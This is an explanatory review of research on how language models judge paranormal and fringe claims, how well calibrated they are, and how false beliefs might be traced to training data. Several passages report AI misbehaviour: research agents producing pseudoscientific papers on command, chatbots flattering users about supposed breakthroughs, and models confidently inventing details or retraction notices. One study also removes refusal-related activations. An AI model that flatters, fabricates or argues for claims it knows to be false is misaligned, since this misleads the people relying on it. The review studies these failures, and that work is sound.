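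Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four newer models whether 50 popular myths were true. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%, compared with figures of 63% and 51% for people. Two of the myths concern the paranormal. One is that extrasensory perception is scientifically established, which a model could reject while still treating telepathy as possible.

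Most of the models were easy to sway. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a passage defending each myth, then put that passage in the prompt. With the passage included, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. The researchers could not tell whether the models' usual scepticism came from training on more refutations than endorsements or from something else.

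### Which speaker sounds credible?

The most detailed study of spiritual claims is *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, November 2026). It covers six models, all weaker than today's best: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Guan began with an existing survey in which people in 24 countries rated the credibility of obscure New Age statements from 1 to 7. One statement described the cosmos "as an interface between faith and empathy". Some people saw it attributed to a particle physicist and others to a spiritual leader. In a sample of 301, statements attributed to the physicist scored 0.64 points higher.

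Each model rated the same statements twice, once as itself and once in the role of each participant. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of the twelve combinations of model and format, and the other two were practically tied. Guan then rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary, with phrases such as "an interface between entropy and symmetry". The new versions were just as meaningless, but the models now favoured the physicist in ten of the twelve combinations, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell.

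The models seem to give higher credibility ratings to speakers whose style fits their role. "Credible" is ambiguous here, because a physicist who talks like a guru may be less credible as a physicist. The ratings therefore don't show that models would favor a guru's claim over a physicist's on a factual question. Guan also used only two statements in each style.

### When an expert calls it a mystery

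In another study, Guan tested how models respond when an expert cannot explain a belief. The model played a real survey participant who held a religious or scientific belief without knowing how it worked. After rating its confidence from 1 to 7, the model had to imagine that a trusted expert, who shared the belief, had said of the mechanism either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery". It then rated its confidence again:

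| Kind of belief and expert's answer | Change in people's confidence | Change across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, "unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Religious, "mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Scientific, "unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Scientific, "mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

Hearing "mystery" made people somewhat less confident in both their scientific and religious beliefs. Models playing those people became less confident in science, but their confidence in religion barely changed. The models' starting confidence was close to the participants' own, so a model can state a believer's view accurately and still misjudge how that believer would react to new information. The same could happen when a historian asks a model to answer as a Theosophist of 1903.

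When the models answered as themselves, they rated the religious beliefs much lower from the start (2.1 to 3.4) than the scientific ones (5.5 to 6.1), so they evidently did not avoid expressing doubt about religion.

### The forecaster and the river spirit

Guan's third study gave the models a record of each speaker's accuracy. In an invented village called Harrow, Oren and Teo predict the state of the river every week. A log shows that one of them was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. One of them then explains a local event, either naturally or through a spirit. For example, the summer fever starts in the goat pens, or the spirits of the burial ground send it. The model gives the probability that the explanation is true, from 0 to 100. Guan measured

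source contrast = credence when the better forecaster says it − credence when the worse one does

Guan also repeated the test with a prompt that cast the model as a lifelong villager in a place where everyone knows that spirits exist. The table gives the contrasts in points:

| Model | Natural | Spiritual | Natural, as villager | Spiritual, as villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
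| Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more weight on natural causes, but hardly more on spirits. The second result is hard to interpret because, by Bayes' theorem, the effect of an endorsement depends on the model's starting probability. Suppose the forecaster's 90% accuracy applied fully to spirits, so that his endorsement multiplied the odds by 9. A model that started at 5% would rise to 32%, 27 points higher than with a 50% forecaster. A model that started at 1 in 10,000 would rise only to about 0.09%, which looks like zero on this scale. Without an endorsement, the models gave the spiritual explanations average probabilities between 0 and 7%, so either starting point is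 possible.

The villager prompt helps test whether those low starting probabilities explain the gap, because it raised them to 26–63%. Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek still gave the forecaster's record less weight for claims about spirits, which suggests that they treated it as irrelevant to those claims. Qwen's gap disappeared, so its earlier result may have reflected the low starting point. But the models may have been playing the role of a believer, and all except Sonnet answered each villager prompt only once.

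In some versions, the better forecaster also explained his method. When he credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, the contrast on natural causes was about 5 to 18 points lower. For GPT-5 it fell from 11.5 to −4.7. This drop may be reasonable even though his record was the same in both cases, since someone who misunderstands his own success might also misjudge what causes a fever. Crediting the spirit raised the contrast on spiritual explanations only for Sonnet in the villager role, from 3.0 to 14.4.

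The models gave much higher probabilities to claims from mainstream religion. Six real-world claims, such as that God answers prayer, averaged 27–45%. This could be because the models were trained to treat religion respectfully, or because many educated people hold these beliefs.

### The charge of bias

Some supporters of parapsychology consider this scepticism a fault inherited from the training data. In *UnityGPT vs. ChatGPT*, Abraham and Curry (2023) argue that ChatGPT learned from mainstream internet sources that dismiss the field, particularly Wikipedia, which they say is policed by organised sceptics. They also argue that journals' reluctance to publish unconventional research keeps it out of the training data and so builds today's orthodoxy into the tools that future researchers will use.

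Their alternative is UnityGPT, which Curry created. It searches a library of about 80,000 paragraph-sized passages, including every article in the first 36 volumes of the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*. It sends the ten passages closest in meaning to a user's question to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which writes an answer with references. UnityGPT therefore changes the documents in the model's prompt without training the model further.

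This is a useful way to find obscure papers. Abraham and Curry also expect it to give more balanced answers, but this is doubtful if most of the library favours one side. Koopman and Zuccon's experiment shows how readily a model's answer can follow a supporting passage. A fairer tool would also retrieve failed replications and critical reviews.

A belief learned from Wikipedia can still be correct, though Abraham and Curry may be right about where the scepticism comes from. Given the weak replication record for psi, a well-calibrated model would also say that telepathy is probably not real. The complaint is stronger if a model omits or misdescribes relevant studies, because a reader then cannot judge the evidence.

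### What post-training may add

Post-training could also make models more sceptical, whatever they learned in pretraining. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in three small open models by removing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests, which partly imitates undoing safety training. Average agreement with 13 supernatural claims rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3.

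Adding a "consciousness vector", a pattern associated with claiming to be conscious, raised it further, to 2.11. When Guan tried a similar vector on two other models, it made them agree more with almost any statement about themselves. In one of them, it shifted ratings of mental attributes by 3.5 points out of 9 and ratings of plainly false claims, such as holding a passport, by 3.4. Kim and colleagues' vector may therefore have made their models more likely to agree with claims in general. The researchers describe the changed answers as more human-like, but such answers would be better calibrated only if most people were right about the supernatural.

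A cleaner test would put the same paranormal questions to a model before and after post-training. General research on calibration suggests that the model's stated probabilities would change even if its underlying views did not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises evidence that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training worsens their calibration even when it improves accuracy. This is partly because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 25% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

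Damage to a model's calibration may be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored good calibration in a small Qwen3 model that reinforcement learning had made less reliable.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families reported more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. This is worrying for unverifiable reports, because a model asked about an obscure apparition may have little information about it and invent the details.

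Counting cautious phrases is a poor way to measure calibration. An auditing prompt in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) relies on the assumption that a well-calibrated model hedges on at least 67% of contested topics. Hedging is reasonable for the cause of the Bronze Age collapse, one of the prompt's examples, but a model asked about N-rays is better calibrated if it flatly denies that they exist.

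### A test that separates bias from calibration

Researchers could give models the preregistered plans of parapsychology experiments and ask for the probability that each experiment will support its hypothesis. People disagree about whether telepathy exists, but researchers could check each forecast against the experiment's recorded result. The results would have to be unpublished or newer than the models' training data, so that the models could not have memorized them.

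Wiseman and Watt's 16% success rate for preregistered parapsychology hypotheses suggests that a calibrated model's forecasts for a similar set would average about 16%, whatever text its scepticism came from. An average of 5% would be too pessimistic and would support Abraham and Curry's argument. Even a model that assigns zero probability to psi should give these hypotheses some chance of success, because some experiments reach statistical significance by luck.

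The test also needs ordinary psychology experiments, because a model might underestimate the probability of every kind of claim. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found this problem in biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. They showed models up to 16 experimental results related to a hypothesis, then asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, but their probabilities were generally too low, so their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%.

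Igoe and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, and the best version reached 0.177. When they left one of the three areas of biology out of training, the model's good calibration carried over to that area, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Similar training might therefore correct a model's forecasts about parapsychology on average without teaching it which experiments to trust.

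Another part of the test would measure how strongly evidence moves the model. Igoe and colleagues measure this by the logarithm of the Bayes factor implied by the change in credence, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as one from 10% to 53%. Researchers could describe the same method and result twice, once as a telepathy experiment and once as a memory experiment. A model may reasonably start with a much lower credence in telepathy, but the result should carry about the same weight in both versions. Giving it less weight in the telepathy version would require a justification, such as a higher rate of fraud or error in telepathy experiments.

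### Recognising a bad paper

A model that rejects a false claim in a short answer may still fail to spot it in an article. In August 2024, Schmitz gave four chatbots a nonsense genetics paper that a journalist had written under the name of the cartoon character Yosemite Sam to expose careless journals (*Use of large language models to identify pseudo‐information*, 2025). ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the paper as a likely parody. Gemini did not, and Copilot called the study design robust.

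Ten days later, Schmitz asked each chatbot to answer 20 reworded prompts about the article all at once. ChatGPT-4o now concluded that the paper "offers valuable insights". Only Claude still warned of serious problems, though it no longer clearly identified the joke. The test used one article and models that are now more than two years old, and the long list of prompts may have encouraged superficial answers.

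*PseudoBench* (2026) tested whether newer systems would produce pseudoscience themselves. Seven research agents, running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, received 200 absurd claims, including some about souls and mystic energy. They were instructed to carry out research supporting each claim and write it up as a paper. They almost never refused, and averaged 3.5 to 14 minutes per paper, depending on the system.

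No agent scored above 27.4% for resistance on the benchmark, but that figure overstates the problem. Resistance is 100 minus the average of three scores: the paper's quality, its faithfulness to the claim and its persuasiveness. A well-written paper that completely rejected the claim could score 100, 0 and 0, which gives a resistance of only 67%. The agents also had instructions to support the claims, so the results measure obedience more than belief.

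On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers scored about 74 for preserving claims about mysticism or mathematics, and about 86 for claims about physics, engineering or the earth. The researchers suggest that agents are less likely to resist a claim when it resembles ordinary science and is hard to check. Parapsychology papers fit that description better than most writing about souls does.

Long conversations can have a similar effect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real chats in which, over roughly 15 to 60 exchanges, an AI repeatedly praised users' supposed breakthroughs in physics and mathematics. The users became more certain, and the AI rarely challenged them.

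### Chatbots as referees on life after death

In their article for the Society for Psychical Research, Houran and Laythe had ChatGPT-4o and GitHub Copilot grade the researchers' equation for survival after death against eight standards of good argument proposed by the philosopher Michael Sudduth. The equation estimates how much of the variation in reports such as near-death experiences has known explanations, including fraud, suggestion and mental illness. It attributes 69.7% of the variation to these explanations and possible psychic abilities of living people combined.

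The overall marks of 72% and 81% are inflated because each of the eight standards was scored from 1 to 4, so the worst possible paper would still get 8 points out of 32, or 25%. If that minimum is counted as zero, the marks are 62.5% and 75%. The two chatbots gave the same mark on only two of the standards, and their overall agreement was slightly worse than chance (a weighted kappa of −0.22).

ChatGPT and Copilot even disagreed about what the papers contained. ChatGPT criticised the papers' use of a legal test for expert evidence. Copilot gave them full marks on that standard and wrote that they used no "legal proofs". The article's abstract nevertheless says that both programs flagged this weakness, and its authors accept that one of their papers discussed the legal test.

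The marks are not evidence about whether anyone survives death, because the standards concern how well an argument is made. Houran and Laythe acknowledge that chatbots can be overconfident and miss hidden assumptions, and they suggest adding human experts. They also propose that the unexplained 30.3% could serve as a prior probability of survival. That is a mistake, because we can't tell from a gap in the known explanations how likely any one new explanation is.

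A different chatbot, or the same one on another website, might have given different ratings. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through its API but answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs on the website. Nearly all the models agreed on two easier claims, one well established and one long refuted, so tests on famous examples would have missed these differences.

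Getting the same answer repeatedly is not much reassurance either. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompts, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8%. Anyone assessing the survival equation would learn more from checking ChatGPT's individual objections than from its mark of 72%.

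## Can a false belief be traced to the document it came from?

Researchers can sometimes trace an odd phrase to a particular document. A false belief is much harder to trace, because it can come from thousands of documents that the model cannot reproduce, or be a guess that appears in none of them.

### The history of a nonsense phrase

The best-known attempt to trace one concerns the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which came from a scanning error and probably also from a Farsi translation error. One of the scanned papers, from 1959, has "vegetative cell wall" in one column and "electron microscopy" beside it in the next. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019.

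According to Retraction Watch (2025), a website that reports on withdrawn research, a Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym pointed out in November 2022 that a paper on wastewater contained the phrase. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, found it in other papers and suggested the column explanation. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024 for several reasons, including a compromised peer review. Another publisher, MDPI, changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in one of its articles. Elsevier at first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

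When Snoswell and colleagues prompted successive models with snippets of the 1950s papers, GPT-3 was the earliest model to produce the phrase. The 17 most likely completions from GPT-3.5 all contained it, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it.

The test shows that GPT-3 had learned to produce the phrase in that setting. It is weaker evidence of when the phrase entered the training data. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so the phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorising it.

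The test does not identify the document either. The prompts came from the old papers, which suggests that the model learned the phrase from the bad scans, but a model that had learned it from the Iranian abstracts might also insert it into a passage about bacteria. Snoswell and colleagues compared developers' disclosures about their training data and named Common Crawl as the "most likely" route. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, they could do this only because OpenAI had mentioned Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

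Language models can't have started the spread of the phrase, since the 2017 and 2019 papers appeared before GPT-3. The models may explain why the phrase became more common in the 2020s, but translation software and copying between papers could have had the same effect. The method also works only for errors that somebody has already noticed.

### What counts as memorisation

Prompting a model with part of a document tests memorisation, its ability to reproduce specific training text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, use a common definition. They give a model 32 tokens from its training data, let it choose the most probable next token 32 times, and compare the result with the original:

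score = matching tokens ÷ 32

A passage counts as memorised only if its score is 1. The comparison goes position by position, so a model that skips one word at the start but gets everything else right could score close to zero.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models whose training data is public. Within each family, larger models memorised more. Rates differed much more between families, by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, trained on computer code, memorised nearly 10% of the sampled passages. OLMo 3, though more capable than OLMo 2, had a lower rate at the same sizes, which the researchers attribute to OLMo 3's larger corpus.

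Repetition also makes memorisation more likely. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to a passage before it could recite much of it. By the paper's extrapolation, a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested models of that size directly by training them further on a set of documents. One pass was enough to memorise about 5% of the documents. After six passes, Llama 2 had memorised 47% and Llama 3.1 67%.

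Those documents came in one block at the end of training, which probably makes them easier to memorise than text scattered through a pretraining corpus. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages during pretraining and found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and that models can forget a passage that does not appear again. A model is therefore unlikely to recite a parapsychology article that occurs once among trillions of tokens, but it might recite one that appears in dozens of Common Crawl snapshots.

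### Reciting is not believing

A model could memorise both Blondlot's paper on N-rays and Wood's letter refuting it. It cannot consistently believe both, so its ability to recite Blondlot's paper does not show which one it believes.

Repeating a text in training makes it easier for a model to recite. But Slocum and colleagues found, with an egregious claim, that repetition can weaken the model's belief if it replaces varied texts. A model can also learn a claim without learning its wording. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, more than half of the false answers left out the figure given in the posts.

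This makes a belief hard to trace. If a model generates the claim that telepathy is well established, the cause could be one memorised sentence, hundreds of journal articles that it can't reproduce, or a general tendency to treat academic prose as reliable. Researchers have three main ways to investigate.

### Searching the training text

The quickest way to trace a false belief is to search the model's training data for the words it produced. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The system searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data, including the post-training data. Its index lists the position of every possible passage in sorted order, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

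The system first finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the corpus. It keeps the most unusual ones, about 23 for an answer of average length, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processors. Users can often follow a link to the original web page.

Liu and colleagues warn that a training document containing the same words as the model's output may have nothing to do with why the model gave that answer. The sentence "telepathy is a proven fact" might appear in a believer's blog, or in a sceptic's article that quotes the blog to rebut it.

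Exact search also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this using code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. OCR errors would probably break up matches to a Victorian report in the same way. If the corpus has "tab1e" and the model writes "table", the match ends at that word.

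The largest limitation is that only someone with the full training data can run the search, so outsiders cannot study most commercial models this way.

### Estimating influence

Influence methods estimate how much a training document changed the probability of an answer, even if the two have no words in common. They compare the gradients that the answer and the document would each produce in training:

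influence ≈ (gradient of answer) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of document)

The matrix H corrects for how changes to the model's parameters interact. If the gradients for the document and the answer point the same way after this correction, training on the document probably made the answer more likely.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied such a method to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, C4, and compared it with BM25, an ordinary keyword search. Keyword search returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. But one more training step on a passage retrieved by the influence method raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a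 passage retrieved by keyword search.

The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the passage that most influenced this answer was about a professor in California with the same first name. The model may simply have associated the name with Ethiopia.

Chang and colleagues also examined 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. At least one of the ten most influential passages supported the model's answer for only 28.5% of these questions, and many of those answers turned out to be correct alternatives. Most of the other influential passages matched only part of the question or answer. Some false answers may therefore not come from a false document, although a supporting passage could have ranked below the top ten.

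Claims that many documents repeat are especially hard to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When one document stated each fact, TRAK, a popular influence method, recovered the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered fewer than 10% of them. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

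Part of the problem is that a document's score averages over all its words, while the evidence for a fact may be in only a few. The usual gradient also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well:

usual gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is 1% of the log-odds gradient, so the tokens the model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. These changes raised the share of correct documents recovered across several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

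The computing resources needed are still a serious obstacle. Chang and colleagues' index took up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens. At the same rate, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would need about 8,000 terabytes, and the index would serve only one model. Newer software can handle much larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran influence methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, but each speed test covered only 512 short passages.

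### Retraining without the document

The most direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the belief disappears. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard but says it is infeasible because each document needs its own training run. Testing every passage in C4 would take 365 million runs.

A more exact measure of influence predicts the effect of changes to the training data almost perfectly, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), but computing it normally means working backwards through the entire training run for each answer. Estimates that need less computation are less reliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which these estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

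Retraining a model without one document can't always show whether that document contributed to a belief, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose 50 articles say that a medium's raps came from spirits, and any 30 of them are enough for a model to learn that belief. Removing any one article leaves 49, so the belief survives. Each article would therefore seem to have no effect, although removing all 50 would eliminate the belief.

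For fringe material, it makes more sense to remove a whole group, such as every article from one journal:

group effect = credence with the group − credence without it

A researcher could measure this in small models, training several copies of each version because results vary between runs. Large models might respond differently. The three methods also work well together. Text search can find candidate documents, influence estimates can add some that use different words, and retraining can test the whole group.

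| Method | Main cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text search | A large index of the full corpus | Paraphrases, scanning errors, whether the match had any effect |
| Influence estimates | Gradients for every document, for each model | Claims repeated across many documents, errors in the estimate |
| Retraining | At least one training run per document or group | Beliefs that survive the loss of any one document |

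### Retracted papers

A retracted paper can be hard to recognize in training data, even though the journal usually explains why it was withdrawn. Publishers normally leave the article online with a link to the retraction notice, but older copies elsewhere may not have the link. A deduplication filter could make this worse, because a copy stamped "retracted" and an unstamped one are nearly identical, and the filter might keep only the unstamped one.

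*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether three open models without web access recognised 161 retracted papers from their titles and abstracts. The papers had attracted unusual attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

| Model | Retracted papers recognised |
|---|---|
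| GPT OSS 120B | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% |

The models had some real information, because all three recognised the same 14 papers, while independent guesses would have produced an overlap of about 0.5 papers. But even their correct answers usually came with wrong explanations. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but according to the official notice, the paper did not accurately describe the materials, the measurements or the data processing.

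When the models wrongly said that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned a retraction. They seem to have searched the prompt instead of recalling the paper's history. If 10% of the papers on a reading list were retracted and GPT OSS said that a particular one was not, the probability that it was retracted would fall only to about 8.4%.

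When Thelwall gave the models the full text of 34,070 other articles, they produced only 55 false claims of retraction, some with detailed, invented notices. Three articles in that collection had in fact been retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". With the full text, the models got eight of nine answers about them right. A label evidently helps when it is in the prompt, though warnings help much less when they accompany training documents.

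A model that can recognise a retraction may also fail to use that information in its answers. Thelwall cites a 2025 study, written with four colleagues, which suggested that models might never take an article's retraction into account when answering a question about the article. None of the three models in the 2026 test is among today's strongest. A model with web access could look up the retraction notice, but only if it ran a search to check.

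Much discredited science has no retraction notice. Soal's telepathy reports, for example, were published decades before Markwick uncovered the fraud in them, so a developer who wants to connect the reports to his finding has to record the link separately.

### A provenance record for an archival document

A provenance record would include that link, the document's origin, and the history of its copies. The table lists what a useful record for a fringe document would contain.

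| Field | What to record | A mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Author and type | Who wrote it, and whether it is a witness's letter, an experiment or a review | Counting a sceptic's quotation as support for a claim |
| Date | When the author wrote it, when this issue appeared, and the dates of any later notes | Dating a 1940s journal issue to the year the series began |
| Chain of custody | Who has held the original, and who made each copy | Treating three copies of one letter as three witnesses |
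| Scan quality | The software, whether it read columns correctly, and the error rate in a checked sample | Creating another "vegetative electron microscopy" |
| Later findings | Any retraction, refutation or failed replication, with its date and a link | Presenting Soal's results as sound |

The last field needs the most care. Findings can appear long after an archive scans a document, so someone has to update the record. The field should also distinguish "nobody has investigated" from "investigators found no explanation", because a blank could mean either and the two justify different levels of confidence in a ghost story.

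The record also has to stay attached to the text through every stage of filtering. A permanent identifier for each document would be enough, even if the model never sees the record in training. If a journal retracted a paper, the developer could find every copy in the corpus, remove them before the next training run, and add the retraction notice.

### What disclosure rules require

Current rules require much less. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission released a template for this in July 2025. Providers use it to name the large public datasets they used and to describe their licensed, user and synthetic data. For text they collected from the web themselves, they must give the collection period and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

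This would probably reveal whether a provider had collected a lot of text from a large paranormal website, but not which pages survived filtering. All the scans on archive.org would share one entry. The template has no fields for a document's author, date of writing, scan quality or later refutation. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

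California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners of the data, the number and types of data points, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data. It doesn't require the history of individual documents either.

*What's In My Big Data?* refers to repeated calls for better data documentation and notes that some of the most influential models have become less open about their data. A record for every document might be impractical for a corpus of billions of web pages, but an archive of a few thousand psychical research papers could publish one with each scan.

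The European template would still have helped with "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues depended on OpenAI choosing to name Common Crawl, whereas a provider covered by the Act must name a dataset of that size. Even with the template, they would have needed to search the training text to find the page that introduced the phrase.

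## What is a rare fringe archive worth, and should it be trained on?

A small fringe archive adds almost nothing to a language model's general ability, but it may supply nearly all of the model's training text about an obscure spirit medium or haunting. Historians usually gain the most from the archive, and they need the original documents whether or not a model trains on them. Letting a model search unverifiable reports is therefore usually better than training it on them.

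### Three kinds of value

A new archive can improve a model's predictions of text in general, teach it facts that appear nowhere else, or give historians evidence, and it may do one of these without the others. Harvard's digitised books are useful for general training partly because they are long. According to the Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, 60% of the volumes contain at least 100,000 tokens. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* that the developers of K2-V2, an open reasoning model, used the books as long training documents. One-page letters about ghosts lack this advantage, but one of them may be the only surviving account of a séance.

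To a model, an archive is worth the difference it makes when a developer adds it to everything else. This is its marginal value:

marginal value = score with the archive in the corpus − score without it

The measured effect of training on a rare archive depends on the test and on what the corpus already contains. A quiz on the archive's own contents might show a large change even if a broad exam shows none. A second scan of *Phantasms of the Living* would add little to a corpus that has the book, but unpublished notes from the interviews behind it could add facts that no model has been trained on.

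An archive can be rare and still add little value to training data. A handwritten list of 10,000 random card draws from a telepathy experiment might be unique, but learning one random sequence doesn't help a model predict another. Text that is hard to predict is not necessarily valuable either. Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a small language model to score 1.39 billion paragraphs from the Harvard books by how hard they were to predict. A high score could mean that a paragraph contains rare information, or just that it was scanned badly.

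Few people have measured how much value a library collection adds to a model's existing training data. When Harvard Law School Library launched its Institutional Data Initiative, it planned to study how digitised newspapers affect what models recall, so that other institutions could judge the potential of their own collections (infoDOCKET, 2024). No one seems to have published such a measurement for a fringe archive. There may be little left to gain for well-documented history, because the best general-purpose models already score above 90% on Underwood and colleagues' knowledge questions without special training on old texts.

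### What historians need

A model trained on an archive is a poor substitute for the archive itself. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel, 2026) warns that language models project modern ideas onto old sources and make systematic errors that do not cancel out in a large sample.

Johansen and colleagues show the problem with a simple program that guessed the sex of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers from their names and was right 81% of the time. When the researchers used its guesses to estimate the gap between men's and women's incomes in 1920, they got 0.713 log points instead of the true 0.822. They looked up the true sex of 326 randomly chosen taxpayers and used the program's errors on that sample to correct the estimate, which rose to 0.814.

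The same approach would work for psychical research. Suppose a model reads 10,000 letters and reports that 40% of those the historian has not checked describe an apparition at the time of a death. In 500 randomly chosen letters that the historian does check, the model finds 42% and the historian finds 30%. The corrected figure is

40% − (42% − 30%) = 28%

A historian can make this correction only by reading the original letters, so a well-catalogued scan remains valuable even if no model is trained on it.

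### The arithmetic of a small archive

Suppose an archive has 100,000 pages with 400 tokens on each, and a developer adds it to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens:

100,000 pages × 400 tokens = 40 million tokens

40 million ÷ 10 trillion = 0.0004%

The assumed 400 tokens per page is low for a printed book. The Open Source Initiative's totals for the Harvard collection work out to about 630 tokens per page, which would make the archive 63 million tokens. The assumed corpus may also be small. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta trained a model on more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. At 400 tokens per page, the archive would be about 0.00013% of that.

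Scanning errors reduce the archive's value further. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on conventional OCR output with models trained on human transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. Averaged over 63 tests, the models trained on OCR output achieved only 30% of the performance for the same amount of computation. Removing errors with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70% (68% in the accompanying chart). If the percentages also apply to tokens, the archive is worth

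40 million × 0.30 = 12 million clean tokens

as raw OCR output, or about 27 million after simple cleaning. This conversion is rough because Levine and colleagues measured performance for a given amount of computation, not the value of each token.

The quality of the scans also varies between collections. Kocur searched the Polish corpus for words that looked damaged, such as those with a digit next to a letter. They made up 1.83% of words in Internet Archive scans and 0.26% in carefully transcribed texts, which suggests that OCR damaged about 1.57% of the scanned words. The check misses errors that produce normal-looking words, so the true rate is higher. Even so, the Polish scans are probably much cleaner than the example that Levine and colleagues show from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, in which errors make whole lines unreadable. A cleanly printed journal could be worth far more than 30%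 of its length, and faded carbon copies far less.

Newer OCR software uses vision-language models, which can guess a damaged word from its context. In a test on an old newspaper advertisement, one such model restored "Storage-Rooms" where the conventional software produced "Ste age Revs". But these models can also insert words that were never on the page, and Levine and colleagues found that they add modern facts to old texts. This is a particular risk for a fringe archive, where a strange word may be the correct reading.

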